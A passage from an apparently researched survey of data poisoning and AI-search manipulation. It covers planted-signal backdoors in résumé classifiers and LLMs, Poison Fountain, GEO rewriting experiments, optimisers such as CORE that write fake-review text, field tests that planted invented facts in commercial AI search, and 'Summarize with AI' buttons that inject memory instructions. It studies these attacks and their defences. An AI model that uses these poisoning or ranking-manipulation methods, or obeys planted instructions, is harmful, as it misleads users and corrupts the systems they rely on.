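S(α) ≥ 1 − ξ × (Δ + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε) × (1 − α)/α

Here ε measures how far the learner is from optimal. It is 0 for a perfect learner and must be below 0.5. Δ is the largest gap, among ordinary résumés that look marked, between the probability of the most likely label and that of the group's chosen label. In the worst case Δ is 1. With ε at 0.1, the 100 freelancers' guarantee falls from 95% to about 92.5%. A better learner is therefore easier for the group to steer, because it picks up rare patterns more reliably. (The bound in the original conference paper treated ε differently, and Hardt and colleagues corrected it in 2024.)

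Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on almost 30,000 real résumés with DistilBERT, a small language model. The mark was a rarely used dash, inserted after every 20 words. When the group could change both the text and the label, it succeeded reliably with well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When it could change only the text, it needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the chosen label, which was 1 to 5% of the whole dataset. Even then, it could only get the label included among the model's answers, not reliably make it the first choice. Training the model for longer made small groups more effective, as the theory predicts.

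People who publish on the open web are closer to the stronger position, because a language model learns to predict the next words, and someone who writes both a signal and the words after it controls the equivalent of the label. The 250-document backdoor can be seen as an extreme case of this strategy, using a signal that almost never occurs naturally. It is also the closest thing to a test of the strategy on large generative models, although no protest group was involved.

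*Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) shows that collective action is harder under differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can learn from any one example. Separate groups can also interfere with each other. In the bound by Battiloro and colleagues, a group's guarantee weakens when others use a similar signal for a different purpose, and *Algorithmic Collective Action With Two Collectives* reports that adding one more group made the outcome of a résumé experiment much more complicated. But members of a group can pool their data to estimate in advance whether their plan will work, using a method from *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025).

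These results provide little evidence about Poison Fountain, whose supporters want to make models worse in general. To do that, they have to affect inputs they never see, while the freelancers only need to succeed on inputs that contain their mark.

General sabotage also has a recruitment problem. Hardt and colleagues consider people who pay a cost *c* to join a group and who would get a fraction γ of the benefit even if they stayed out. Joining is worthwhile only if

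S(α) > c/(1 − γ)

If the cost is 0.1 and outsiders get half the benefit, people should join once the group's success rate passes 20%. If outsiders get 95% of the benefit, the threshold is 200%, which is impossible. Everyone who dislikes AI would benefit about equally from a ruined model, whether or not they helped ruin it. Poison Fountain therefore has to rely on people committed to the cause, which may be why one developer does so much of the work.

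### Withholding data and blocking crawlers

Instead of supplying bad data, a group of users can hold a data strike, in which they stop contributing to a platform or delete what they have contributed. Researchers had studied such strikes before Hardt and colleagues published their theory, and later included them in the broader idea of data leverage, which covers any way of using data contributions to pressure a company.

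A strike usually needs far more people than a planted signal does. If a model's error falls with the 0.1 power of the amount of training data, the withdrawal of a tenth of all contributors would raise the error by only about 1%. As with the artists whose work Dai and Gifford removed, other people's data would mostly fill the gap. A strike has more effect when the strikers have data that nobody else can supply. For example, if the only newspaper in a town withdrew its archive, a model might have very little information about the town's politics. But a strike can't remove data that a developer has already copied.

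Blocking is the simplest way for a website to withhold data. The traditional method is robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers may visit. Crawlers can ignore the file, and *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) found that they obey it only some of the time. Companies such as Cloudflare can enforce a block by refusing crawlers' requests, and by July 2025 more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers.

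Blocking has a more certain effect than poisoning, because the crawler doesn't get any page the server refuses to send. But a site can't poison a crawler's data while blocking that crawler. One of the eight addresses that Zhang and colleagues examined blocked AI crawlers, and none of its generated text had reached Common Crawl.

In a June 2026 Techdirt article, Tori Noble accepts that AI crawlers can overload websites or take them offline, but warns that blocking automated access to the web also harms journalists, researchers and archives such as the Internet Archive.

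### Resistance or sabotage?

Supporters of poisoning see it as resistance to companies that took people's work without asking. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, discusses an article in *The Conversation* that calls poisoning civil disobedience in the tradition of strikes, boycotts and legal action. The article compares it to Rosa Parks's refusal in 1955 to give up her bus seat.

That comparison fits a data strike better than poisoning. Parks openly refused to comply, as do people who withhold their data. A site owner who serves false pages deceives the company that collects them, and any harm falls largely on people who had no part in taking the data. For example, a programmer might get code that fails, and the rabies story misled DuckDuckGo's users. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage".

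One reply is that a company has no right to accurate data if it takes pages against their owner's wishes. This is a reasonable defence of a trap that robots.txt marks as off limits, because only crawlers that ignore the rules will enter it. But the public Nepenthes maze is open to all crawlers, and Poison Fountain's feed returns generated text even when a crawler requests robots.txt, so crawlers that follow the rules get no warning.

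Poisoning may harm small developers more than large companies, though no one has measured this. Many small developers depend on free collections such as Common Crawl and FineWeb, where researchers have found trap pages. Large companies can pay for licensed data and additional checks. Poisoning could therefore strengthen the companies that its supporters most want to weaken.

Wilkowski doubts that poisoning works as resistance. He argues that an effective attack would have to make AI useless for at least some of its most important purposes, which are also the ones where failures would hurt people most.

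Supporters of poisoning could answer that it doesn't need to ruin a model, because the fear that free web pages are poisoned might lead developers to prefer paying known publishers for reliable text. The amounts of poison measured so far give developers little reason to worry. Traps like AI Labyrinth are easier to defend than poisoning, because they make unwanted crawling more expensive without deliberately giving anyone false information.

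## How pages are written to influence AI search answers

Marketers who want AI search to recommend their clients can edit the web pages it retrieves, and the changes may affect answers within days. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) introduced generative engine optimization and reported the first large test of it, which was presented at the KDD data-mining conference in 2024. The practice is now a sizeable business. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) linked about 466,000 promotional placements on three Chinese platforms to a single paid-content operation.

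### The original experiment

Aggarwal and colleagues collected 10,000 questions from nine sources, including real Bing and Google searches, Reddit posts and Oxford essay papers. Four fifths were requests for information rather than for a product or a particular website. For each question, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the text of the top five Google results and had it write an answer with citations. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it, and generated the answer again.

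They tried nine ways of rewriting a page. Some added statistics, quotations or references to credible sources. Others made the writing more authoritative, more fluent, simpler or more technical, or used more unusual words. The last was keyword stuffing, an old search-engine trick of repeating likely search terms on the page.

The main measure was the share of the answer that cites a page, with more weight on early sentences. For a page *c* and an answer with *N* sentences:

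visibility(c) = Σ [words(s) × e^(−position(s)/N)] / total words

The sum covers the sentences *s* that cite the page. If a sentence cited several pages, the researchers divided its word count among them. In a five-sentence answer, a word in the first sentence counts 2.2 times as much as a word in the last. The researchers then scaled the scores so that they add up to 100% across the pages cited in an answer.

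| Rewriting method | Share of the answer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | – |
| Keyword stuffing | 17.7% | −8% |
| Authoritative style | 21.3% | +10% |
| References to sources | 24.6% | +27% |
| More fluent style | 24.7% | +28% |
| Statistics | 25.2% | +31% |
| Quotations | 27.2% | +41% |

The paper's best-known claim, that GEO can raise visibility by up to 40%, comes from the last row. The page's share rose by 7.9 percentage points from 19.3%, a 41% increase. This doesn't mean 40% more visitors, sales or even citations. The result also applies only to a page already among the five results given to the model, because the researchers did not test how rewriting affects a page's place in the search results.

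They also had GPT-3.5 rate each citation on seven qualities, such as relevance and how likely a user was to click. The paper's other headline figure, a 37% gain on the commercial engine Perplexity, comes from these ratings. The best method gained 21% there when measured by share of the answer. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) counts at least nine quantities that researchers call "visibility", so percentages from different studies often can't be compared.

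### Why statistics and quotations might help

The instructions to GPT-3.5 required a citation after every sentence, from a source that fully supported it. A specific claim is easier to reuse under that rule than a vague one. In one example, the rewriting model added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" to a page about robots and jobs. The example gives no source for the 70%, but the page's visibility rose by 65.5%.

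Another possibility is that language models favour text that looks like evidence. In *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) added quotations to product descriptions and other texts and had several models rank them. The quotations raised the edited item's rank with all four language models but lowered it with a conventional program that scores how well a text matches a query. The language models therefore seem to have responded to something other than a closer match.

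The measure may explain part of the gain. A page with more quotable material can fill more of an answer without being cited any earlier. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection and instead measures how early an answer cites the page. It also argues that the original gains generally shrink once position is taken into account. That is hard to see in the original results, where the figure for quotations is 27.8% without the position weighting and 27.2% with it.

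### When the page has to be found first

On the real web, rewriting a page can also change whether the search engine finds it. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, measured this with a complete search system over 171,003 web pages. A keyword search retrieves passages, a second program reranks them, and GPT-5-mini writes an answer from the top ten. For each of 2,700 questions, the researchers rewrote one page that had reached the top ten, put it back in the index and ran the search again.

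Most of the methods came from Aggarwal and colleagues. AutoGEO, which came from *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), rewrites pages using rules learned from what AI engines tend to cite. The table's last column is the citation rate divided by the share of pages that stayed in the top ten.

| Change to the page | Still in the top ten | Cited | Cited, if in the top ten |
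|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Statistics added to the main text | 90% | 48% | 53% |
| Main text rewritten, average of ten methods | 84% | 47% | 56% |
| Main text rewritten by AutoGEO | 58% | 39% | 67% |
| Titles, headings and other metadata rewritten, average | 83% | 52% | 63% |
| Different edits for each stage of the search | 80% | 58% | 73% |

A test in which the model is given the page directly can measure only the last column. In such a test, AutoGEO would seem to raise the citation rate from 50% to 67%, but in the full system it lowered the rate to 39%. Part of the apparent gain is probably a selection effect, because the pages that stayed in the top ten may have been the most relevant. Most earlier benchmarks, including the original, start from a fixed set of pages and so miss the losses.

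The keyword search ranked rewritten pages lower when they no longer used ordinary words, such as one in which "eating" had become "alimentary routines". The reranker tended to favour pages that answered the question early and ranked pages lower when added text strayed from it. A drop of one place, from tenth to eleventh, kept 5.8% of the pages from reaching the model. Metadata mostly helped the search find a page, while the model took most of its quotations from the main text. The most successful method therefore put key names and numbers in the metadata and the main claim at the start of the text.

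The experiment probably exaggerates the losses. Every page started in the top ten, so even a harmless edit could lower the share of pages there but not raise it. The losses also depend on the type of search. Rewriting the main text reduced the share of pages in the top 20 search results by 9% with keyword search but by only 2% with search that compares meanings, and commercial engines may combine the two.

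A page that matches a question well may also not be cited. Tannenbaum scored how well one organisation's pages matched 199 questions and checked whether the scores predicted citations of its website. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictive accuracy was 0.641 for Gemini and only 0.545 for GPT. The pages dated from two months after the answers, which may have made the scores less predictive.

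### Editing, promotion, fabrication and hidden instructions

In *Humanity's Last Choice*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that when GEO methods are compared, one allowed to rewrite a whole page may beat one limited to a short addition simply because it has more freedom. They propose describing every edit by the part of the page it changes, the operation it performs and the signal it targets, such as authority or prominence.

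Ordinary editing changes how a page presents its facts without changing the facts. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), for instance, instructs the rewriting model not to invent numbers when it adds statistics. The model may still invent them if it has no access to sources, because it then has to rely on memory.

An optimiser program writes promotional text by trial and error. It adds a passage to a product description, checks where an AI system ranks the product, and revises the passage until the rank improves. The result can read like normal advertising, but the program keeps whatever wording raises the rank, whether or not it helps a buyer.

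Fabricated evidence includes invented reviews, awards, test results and precise statistics. Hidden instructions are written for the AI system instead of the reader and are meant to make the model treat part of a page as a command, for example to favour one product. They may be concealed from human visitors.

### Tests on product rankings

Puerto and colleagues tested ordinary editing on about 1,900 queries in six areas, including shopping, video games and news. Only three of 54 combinations of method and area gave a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o-mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best method, putting a summary written for language models at the top of a product description, moved the product up by an average of 0.36 places. Adding statistics to sources for debate questions moved them down by 0.80 places.

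A document's position in the list given to the model mattered far more. Moving a shop product to the top of that list raised it 2.77 places in the answer. Ordinary search optimisation, which tries to improve a page's place in the results, therefore still matters for AI search.

*E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) also found small effects in online shopping. The researchers matched each of 13,746 requests from a Reddit forum about durable products with ten Amazon listings. A language model rewrote one listing without access to the request, since a real seller wouldn't have it either, and five other models ranked the ten products.

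When told in one sentence to make a listing rank higher, GPT-5 rewrote listings in a way that raised them an average of 0.56 places, while GPT-4o-mini's rewrites lowered them by 0.36. The researchers also tested fifteen more detailed instructions with GPT-4.1, and these mostly did worse than the simple one. Listings written like advertisements fell 1.2 to 2.3 places. An automatic search for better instructions improved results for 63 of 75 combinations of instruction and ranking model, but the best instruction it produced still raised listings by only about 0.3 places on average. Using a stronger model to rewrite the listing helped more than refining the instructions for a weaker one.

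Effects are much larger when an optimiser can check the ranking and try again. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, tested a method called CORE on 15 categories of Amazon products. For each search, they tried to promote the last of the ten results. A language model drafted a passage explaining why that product should rank highly and added it to the product's description. CORE then compared the resulting ranking with the desired one and revised the passage until the two were close enough. With the best type of passage, the last product reached first place in 80.3% of trials. Without any added passage, it almost never reached the top five.

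CORE shows how easily added text can sway a model, but a seller would find the result hard to repeat. The researchers gave the products directly to the models, and the optimiser was tested on the same request and competing products it had worked on. The models also mostly kept the order in which the products were listed, so starting with the last product left the most room for improvement.

### Strength and detectability compared

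Nimase and colleagues compared 15 methods under identical conditions, using 729 products and other items as targets. Their benchmark shares its name with the question set by Aggarwal and colleagues but is otherwise unrelated. They shuffled each list into ten different orders and took the item's median rank before and after the edit. The gain is

gain = (rank before − rank after) / (length of list − 1)

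so that 1 means a move from last place to first. In a list of ten, a gain of 0.179 is about 1.6 places.

They also had another language model judge whether each text contained material meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. They set the judge's threshold so that it flagged 6% of unedited texts. The table shows results for their main ranking model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Gain | Moved to first place | Flagged |
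|---|---|---|---|
| Promotional text revised using feedback from the ranking model | 0.179 | 24% | 60% |
| Rewrite combining all the editing styles | 0.125 | 22% | 31% |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 15% | 76% |
| Added statistics | 0.090 | 10% | 74% |
| Authoritative style | 0.083 | 9% | 10% |
| Promotional text written once, without feedback | 0.053 | 7% | 15% |
| Text computed from the ranking model's weights (StealthRank) | 0.031 | 10% | 100% |

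The methods that use full access to the model's weights did worst. They produce odd strings of words tuned to one exact set of instructions, but the benchmark ranked the products with different instructions. Persuasive prose worked better with the new instructions. The strongest method needed an average of 74 trial rankings per product. When a different model wrote its text, the judge flagged only 22% of the results.

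The measured gain can depend more on the evaluation than on the method. The same StealthRank texts had a gain of 0.25 under StealthRank's own evaluation program and 0.05 under the shared one, which used different wording and formatting and shuffled the lists. CORE's 80.3% and the 24% in this table therefore don't show that CORE is more than three times as effective.

### Where optimisation becomes manipulation

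Researchers disagree about when optimisation becomes manipulation. Puerto and colleagues regard improving one's own pages as ethical and apply the term "black-hat" only to adversarial methods. Nimase and colleagues include even stylistic rewriting in a benchmark of "ranking manipulation", and their judge looks for an intention to influence the ranking. By that standard, a true statistic is suspect if the seller added it only to attract citations. AutoGEO's evaluation measures the quality of the whole answer as well as the page's visibility, which suggests that an edit is acceptable if it leaves users no worse off.

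CORE shows how much the choice of standard matters. Jin and colleagues say they "operate entirely within allowed content", unlike attacks that make a model break its rules. But in one version of CORE, a language model writes text in the style of a customer review, describing buying the product and comparing it with alternatives. The purchase never happened, so most shoppers would call this a fake review.

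Bagga and colleagues argue that GEO mostly rewards real improvement. They asked the ranking models to rank manipulative listings lower and flag any that looked questionable, then tested 14 kinds of manipulation, including fake reviews and hidden instructions. Listings that used the most frequently flagged attacks tended to drop the most places.

The researchers next had an optimiser search for instructions that would raise a listing's rank without getting it flagged. One run started with an instruction to use extreme superlatives, which every ranking model flagged every time. The optimiser replaced this with instructions to write in a neutral, factual tone. The models then flagged fewer than 8% of the listings, and the average effect with GPT-5 as the ranking model changed from a loss of 4.14 places to a gain of 0.52.

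This is good evidence that crude hype fails against a model that has been warned about it. It is weaker evidence that the successful listings were honest, because a false claim in a neutral tone could also go unnoticed. Volunteers rated 100 rewritten listings 91% faithful to the originals on average, but all 100 came from one set of instructions that did not start as an attack.

Accuracy seems a better test than intention, since someone can check a claim about a product but can't tell the seller's motive from the page. However, a page can mislead without saying anything false. It may contain a hidden instruction that the shopper never sees, or promotion that nothing identifies as promotion. Wen, Zhang and colleagues objected to unlabeled GEO for the second reason.

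### When everyone optimises

Most experiments change one page and leave competing pages unchanged. If all ten sellers in a list optimise, their average gain in rank must be zero, because the ranks from one to ten always average 5.5. Puerto and colleagues simulated this with their two best methods and found that the gain per seller shrank steadily towards zero as more sellers optimised. Each seller still has a reason to optimise, because anyone who doesn't may fall behind.

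The average can hide large shifts between pages. When Aggarwal and colleagues added references to the text of all five pages at once, the page Google ranked fifth gained 115% in visibility, while the top page lost 30%. They concluded that GEO could help small websites compete with large ones. But a page with a small share of the answer can double it with only a sentence or two more, and a small website still has to reach the top five to benefit.

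### How chance can look like success

AI search often gives different answers to the same question, so a marketer can mistake ordinary variation for the effect of an edit to a page. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each for two countries. Two answers to the same question from the same engine named a different first item 32% of the time. ChatGPT's answers differed even when they were based on the same search query and the same cited websites.

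*Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) found that citations vary even more. When a question was repeated within 24 hours, two answers shared on average 32% to 43% of the sources that appeared in either, depending on the industry. The overlap was about the same between consecutive days, so most of the daily change seems to be random rather than a response to anything website owners did.

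Suppose an engine names a company first in 30% of its answers to some question, and an edit to the company's website has no effect at all. A marketer who checks once before the edit and once after will see the company rise to first place with probability

0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21

If the marketer checks 20 such questions, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.79^20 ≈ 0.99

A report that shows only the best examples will therefore nearly always have a success to show.

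Repeating each question helps, but more slowly than one might expect. With *n* answers before the edit and *n* after, the standard error of the change is

√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / n)

This is about 20 percentage points for ten answers and 6.5 for a hundred. With ten answers, an apparent rise from 30% to 50% could easily be due to chance.

Schulte and colleagues suggested seven or eight repeats for checking whether a brand appears, and Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tested that suggestion. Eight repeats were almost always enough to identify the most frequent first item when it led by at least 40 percentage points. When the lead was ten points or less, eight repeats identified it only about half the time, and 25 repeats about 60% of the time. The researchers recommend measuring many questions before and after an edit, because stability varies far more between questions than between topics or countries.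 *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) also reports the worst result across different wordings of a question, which an average would hide.

Marketers can also create a false success by working only on questions for which the latest answer didn't mention the client. The client's visibility on those questions can't fall, and some mentions will return by chance. Marketers can avoid this by choosing the questions in advance and leaving some comparable pages unedited to see how much their visibility changes on its own.

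## Field tests of planted web content in AI search

In most experiments on rewriting pages, researchers gave a model a prepared list of documents. In 2026 two teams instead posted invented facts on the live web and checked whether commercial AI search services would repeat them. Liu and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, posted articles on popular publishing platforms. Guerra and colleagues, at New York University Abu Dhabi, published one web page for each of 56 data voids.

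### Where AI search services find their sources

To work out where to post, Liu and colleagues first put 120 questions to ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese services in March 2026: DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao. The questions, about half in Chinese and half in English, asked for product comparisons, technical facts, recent news and opinions. The answers contained 17,211 citations of 6,356 websites.

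Some services relied heavily on a few sites. Baidu's Wenxin took 70.8% of its citations from 20 sites, while the equivalent figure for DeepSeek, the least concentrated service, was 20.5%. The most-cited sites also differed between services, partly because some services cite their owners' sites more often than other services do. ByteDance's Doubao took 25.9% of its citations from ByteDance sites, 13.5 times the share that other services took from them. A supplier therefore has to choose publishing platforms to suit the service it wants to influence.

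On average, about eight of a service's ten most-cited sites accepted posts from ordinary users. The researchers tried to open three accounts on each of 22 publishing platforms and to publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. They rated the barriers to both steps as low or medium on 15 platforms. Most platforms reviewed posts within minutes or showed no delay.

This doesn't mean that most citations lead to posts by unknown users, because a service that cites YouTube may be citing a broadcaster's channel. Some popular sources are also hard to post on. Reddit received 572 citations, but new accounts first have to earn "karma" (approval from other users), and moderators delete posts readily.

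### The Cactus Gravity Protocol

In April the researchers wrote articles on three topics and posted each on nine publishing platforms that the AI services favoured. The first was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented method that supposedly reduced bubbles in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%. The second was an invented keyboard. The third was a real question, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, which the articles answered with a made-up statistic attributed to a fictitious research firm. Before posting, the team checked that no AI service or web search already returned the invented names and numbers, which served as traceable markers.

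The team then asked each service five questions per topic every day. Within seven days, eight of the ten services, all but DeepSeek and Qwen, had cited an article about the protocol.

The study's main rates count answers only from the day a service first cited an article. Because they leave out the days before the service had found the content, they are much higher than the rates for the whole week. The last column of the table gives estimated rates for the whole week by topic, assuming the 1,004 answers were spread evenly over the three topics.

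| Topic | Services that cited an article | Answers citing one, after the first citation | Answers with a marker, after the first citation | Answers citing one, whole week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% | about 39% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% | about 9% |
| AI and junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% | about 5% |

The protocol accounts for 129 of the 176 citations and for nearly all the markers. The keyboard was also fictional, but answers to questions about keyboards compare real products, so the planted articles had competition. The made-up statistics appeared in only about 1% of answers to the programmer question, which many people had already written about.

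The team repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, including a late-night soymilk stall, a television show and a theme park. For each subject, they published one post on each of three platforms that had worked well in the first test: Sohu, YouTube and CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers. They then asked all ten services three questions a day about each subject for a week. Of the 2,100 answers, 680 (32.4%) cited a planted post and 604 (28.8%) contained a marker.

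Nine of the ten subjects produced citations, at rates from 22% to 58%. The exception was a scented storage box, whose name the services apparently misread. DeepSeek again cited nothing.

The services repeated the planted details much more often in this second test. Answers with markers were nearly as common as answers with citations, whereas for the protocol they had been about half as common. This may be because some of the new markers were facts that any answer would include, such as the stall's opening hours, while an answer could leave out the number of a white paper on fuel tanks and few readers would notice.

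### Preferred and less preferred sites

To test whether the choice of site matters, Liu and colleagues wrote two matching articles about each of five little-known travel destinations. They put one on a site that AI services often cited and the other on a site that those services rarely or never cited. For all five destinations, the article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first.

The team then added posts on the less preferred sites to see how many each needed to catch up. The best of these sites needed 20. On the worst, a WordPress blog the team hosted itself, 40 posts brought no citation within a week. The destinations and sites differed too much to calculate how many posts on one site equal one on another, but a supplier would do better to choose a suitable site than to post heavily on an obscure one.

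Posting more articles on a preferred site did increase citations, with diminishing returns. The team published articles about six invented devices on Sohu, with a different number for each device, from 1 to 20. The device with one article got 24 citations and the device with 20 got 128, about five times as many. Some of the difference may come from the devices themselves rather than the number of articles.

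### One page in a data void

Guerra and colleagues created their voids in five ways that Golebiewski and boyd had described for ordinary search engines: attaching a false claim to a recent event, coining a term, reviving an obsolete one, renaming a familiar concept, or inviting a loaded question about a conspiracy. One page, for example, explained why small aircraft are always red and opened with the 2026 Singapore Airshow. The matching question was written as if by a visitor asking why so many small aircraft at the show were red.

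The researchers put each of 56 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which gave 504 answers. They counted an answer as a success if it cited the page, used its content without a citation, or listed it among the sources. This happened in 156 answers, or 31.0%. Excluding the 15 pages on new sites not submitted to search engines, the rate was 42.3%.

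The type of site made the largest difference:

| Site | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established, over six years old | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| New, submitted to Google | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
| New, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pages with statistics, references and an early summary, which marketers recommend, did no better than pages without them. However, only ten pages lacked these features, so the test could have missed a small benefit. False claims about recent events succeeded most often, and loaded questions about conspiracies least often. The researchers suggest that assistants may treat such questions more cautiously.

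They also found no evidence that the choice of assistant had a large effect, and their tests rule out a doubling or halving of the odds of success relative to the average assistant. But this result averages over all kinds of site, and the table shows large differences between assistants on the two kinds where planted pages appeared. Gemini repeated pages on the established site twice as often as ChatGPT did, but it repeated pages on new sites only a third as often. Users still can't protect themselves by switching assistants, because which one is safer depends on where the supplier has published, and users don't know that.

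### Warnings and the user's tone

Some of the 156 successes would have been of little use to a supplier. Of the 149 answers that cited or used a planted page, 40 (26.8%) included a warning, for example that a claim was unconfirmed. The other 109, or 21.6% of all 504 answers, passed on planted material without any warning. This is probably a better measure of successful deception than the 31% success rate.

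The tone of the question had no statistically significant effect on whether the planted page appeared, but it did affect the warnings:

| Tone | Planted page appeared | Warning, if cited or used | Cited or used without a warning, share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31% | 16% | 25% |
| Excited | 34% | 25% | 24% |
| Sceptical | 28% | 41% | 15% |

A sceptical question therefore seems to help more than either of the first two columns suggests, although the researchers did not test the combined figure in the last column. Questions that used more of the planted page's own words had the opposite effect, raising the success rate from 31% to 39%. A supplier can exploit this by teaching people which words to search for.

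A test by the security company Lasso found much larger differences between models. *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026) describes how Lasso built a website of gluten-free recipes containing the false claim that colloidal silver heals coeliac disease, and created fake articles endorsing the claim. With the most effective combination of techniques, Llama-4-Maverick promoted the claim in 98% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 84%. Grok and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently resisted.

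The two results may be compatible. A model can check a claim about coeliac disease against what it learned in training, and some models may do this better than others, but no model can check an invented term this way. Lasso also counted only answers that promoted the claim, while Guerra and colleagues counted any appearance of the page.

### Contested topics, belief and training

Both university teams mostly chose subjects with no competing sources, to trace their facts and to avoid misleading anyone about something important. Their success rates are therefore weak evidence about questions such as which laptop to buy or whether a vaccine is safe, for which an assistant can find many good sources. The best evidence on such questions comes from the programmer topic, where about 5% of answers cited the planted articles, but that test covered one topic with nine articles, and a well-funded campaign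 could publish far more. Guerra and colleagues point out that a proper comparison would have to hold the topic constant, and that planting false claims about vaccines for research would be hard to justify.

The test questions also contained the planted name or claim. The Abu Dhabi team assumed that someone had already persuaded the user to ask about it, for example in a forum or group chat. If a campaign got one person in a hundred to ask, and 31% of them received an answer that drew on the planted page, the page would reach about three people in a thousand.

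Neither study measured whether readers believed the answers, which would require an experiment comparing people who saw the planted claim with people who did not. A citation might make a false claim more convincing, but it also lets a careful reader notice that the only source is an unknown blog.

The studies also can't show whether planted pages change a model's weights. The researchers measured answers within weeks, on services that search the web, and then removed the pages they controlled. Copies may remain in crawl archives, but nobody has tested later models for knowledge of the Cactus Gravity Protocol.

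### A hot-dog champion

Journalists and security companies have also documented individual cases. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, ranking himself first based on a South Dakota contest he had invented. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says that within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking as fact. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, the trick took about 20 minutes, and almost nobody had ever searched for the topic.

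Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then tried to take the title with an article about a later contest, but the AI answer still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because several pages now supported his claim, including his own BBC article, which repeated it to say it was false. By then the topic was no longer a data void, and the correction may have strengthened the original lie.

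Companies use the same method for profit. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* lists examples from the BBC's investigation, including cannabis gummies, hair-transplant clinics and firms that sell gold for retirement accounts. Google told the BBC that its AI search summaries were "99% spam-free". Even if that is accurate across all searches, the spam rate could be much higher on the obscure commercial questions that marketers target.

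### Instructions hidden in buttons

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to influence an AI assistant's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. A company's website offers a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this to memory, the note may affect its answers weeks later.

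Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed web links from email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software that generates the buttons is advertised as helping websites "build presence in AI memory".

These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many succeeded. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported problems. The technique changes answers only for the user who clicked the button, so a company has to influence each user's assistant separately. It does not alter the model's weights or the search index, the two main routes by which web content influences AI systems.

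### A false bank login

*Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, by the security company Netcraft, reports a case with more direct potential for harm. When Netcraft's researchers asked Perplexity for the login address of the US bank Wells Fargo, the first link led to a fake login page on Google Sites, a free hosting service, and the real bank appeared further down. This single observation shows that a criminal's page can reach the top of an AI answer. The criminal may not have designed the page for AI search, since fake login pages are much older than chatbots.

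Netcraft's better-known figure measures models' own errors rather than the effect of planted content. The company asked models from the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, and 34% of the 97 web domains in the answers did not belong to the right brand. Most of the wrong domains were unregistered or inactive, and the rest belonged to unrelated businesses. Criminals could set up fake sites at the unused addresses, as a Netcraft executive explains in Security Boulevard's *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns* (2025).

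Netcraft also describes an attacker who targeted programmers with a fake service for the Solana cryptocurrency. The service sent users' payments to the attacker, who promoted it with tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code repositories. At least five people copied the malicious code into public projects. Some of these projects show signs that their owners used AI coding tools, but the owners could have found the code themselves. Netcraft sells services that detect and remove such sites, so it has a commercial interest in the threat.

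### What GEO vendors sell

Marketers who don't want to plant content themselves can hire a GEO vendor. Liu and colleagues examined the advertising of 13 vendors, eight in the Chinese market and five in the English-language market. Most offer to monitor how often AI answers mention a client and to write or rewrite content. The vendors that advertise placing posts across many outside platforms all serve the Chinese market. Their claimed client counts, which nobody has verified, range from five to more than 800.

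Some vendors promise specific results. David Bandurski (2026) of the China Media Project reports that one told the state broadcaster CCTV it guaranteed clients a top-three place on any AI platform. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a longer article, describes vendors that work for listed companies before earnings announcements. For about 50,000 yuan ($7,000) a quarter, they guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask an AI system about the earnings will see the client's version.

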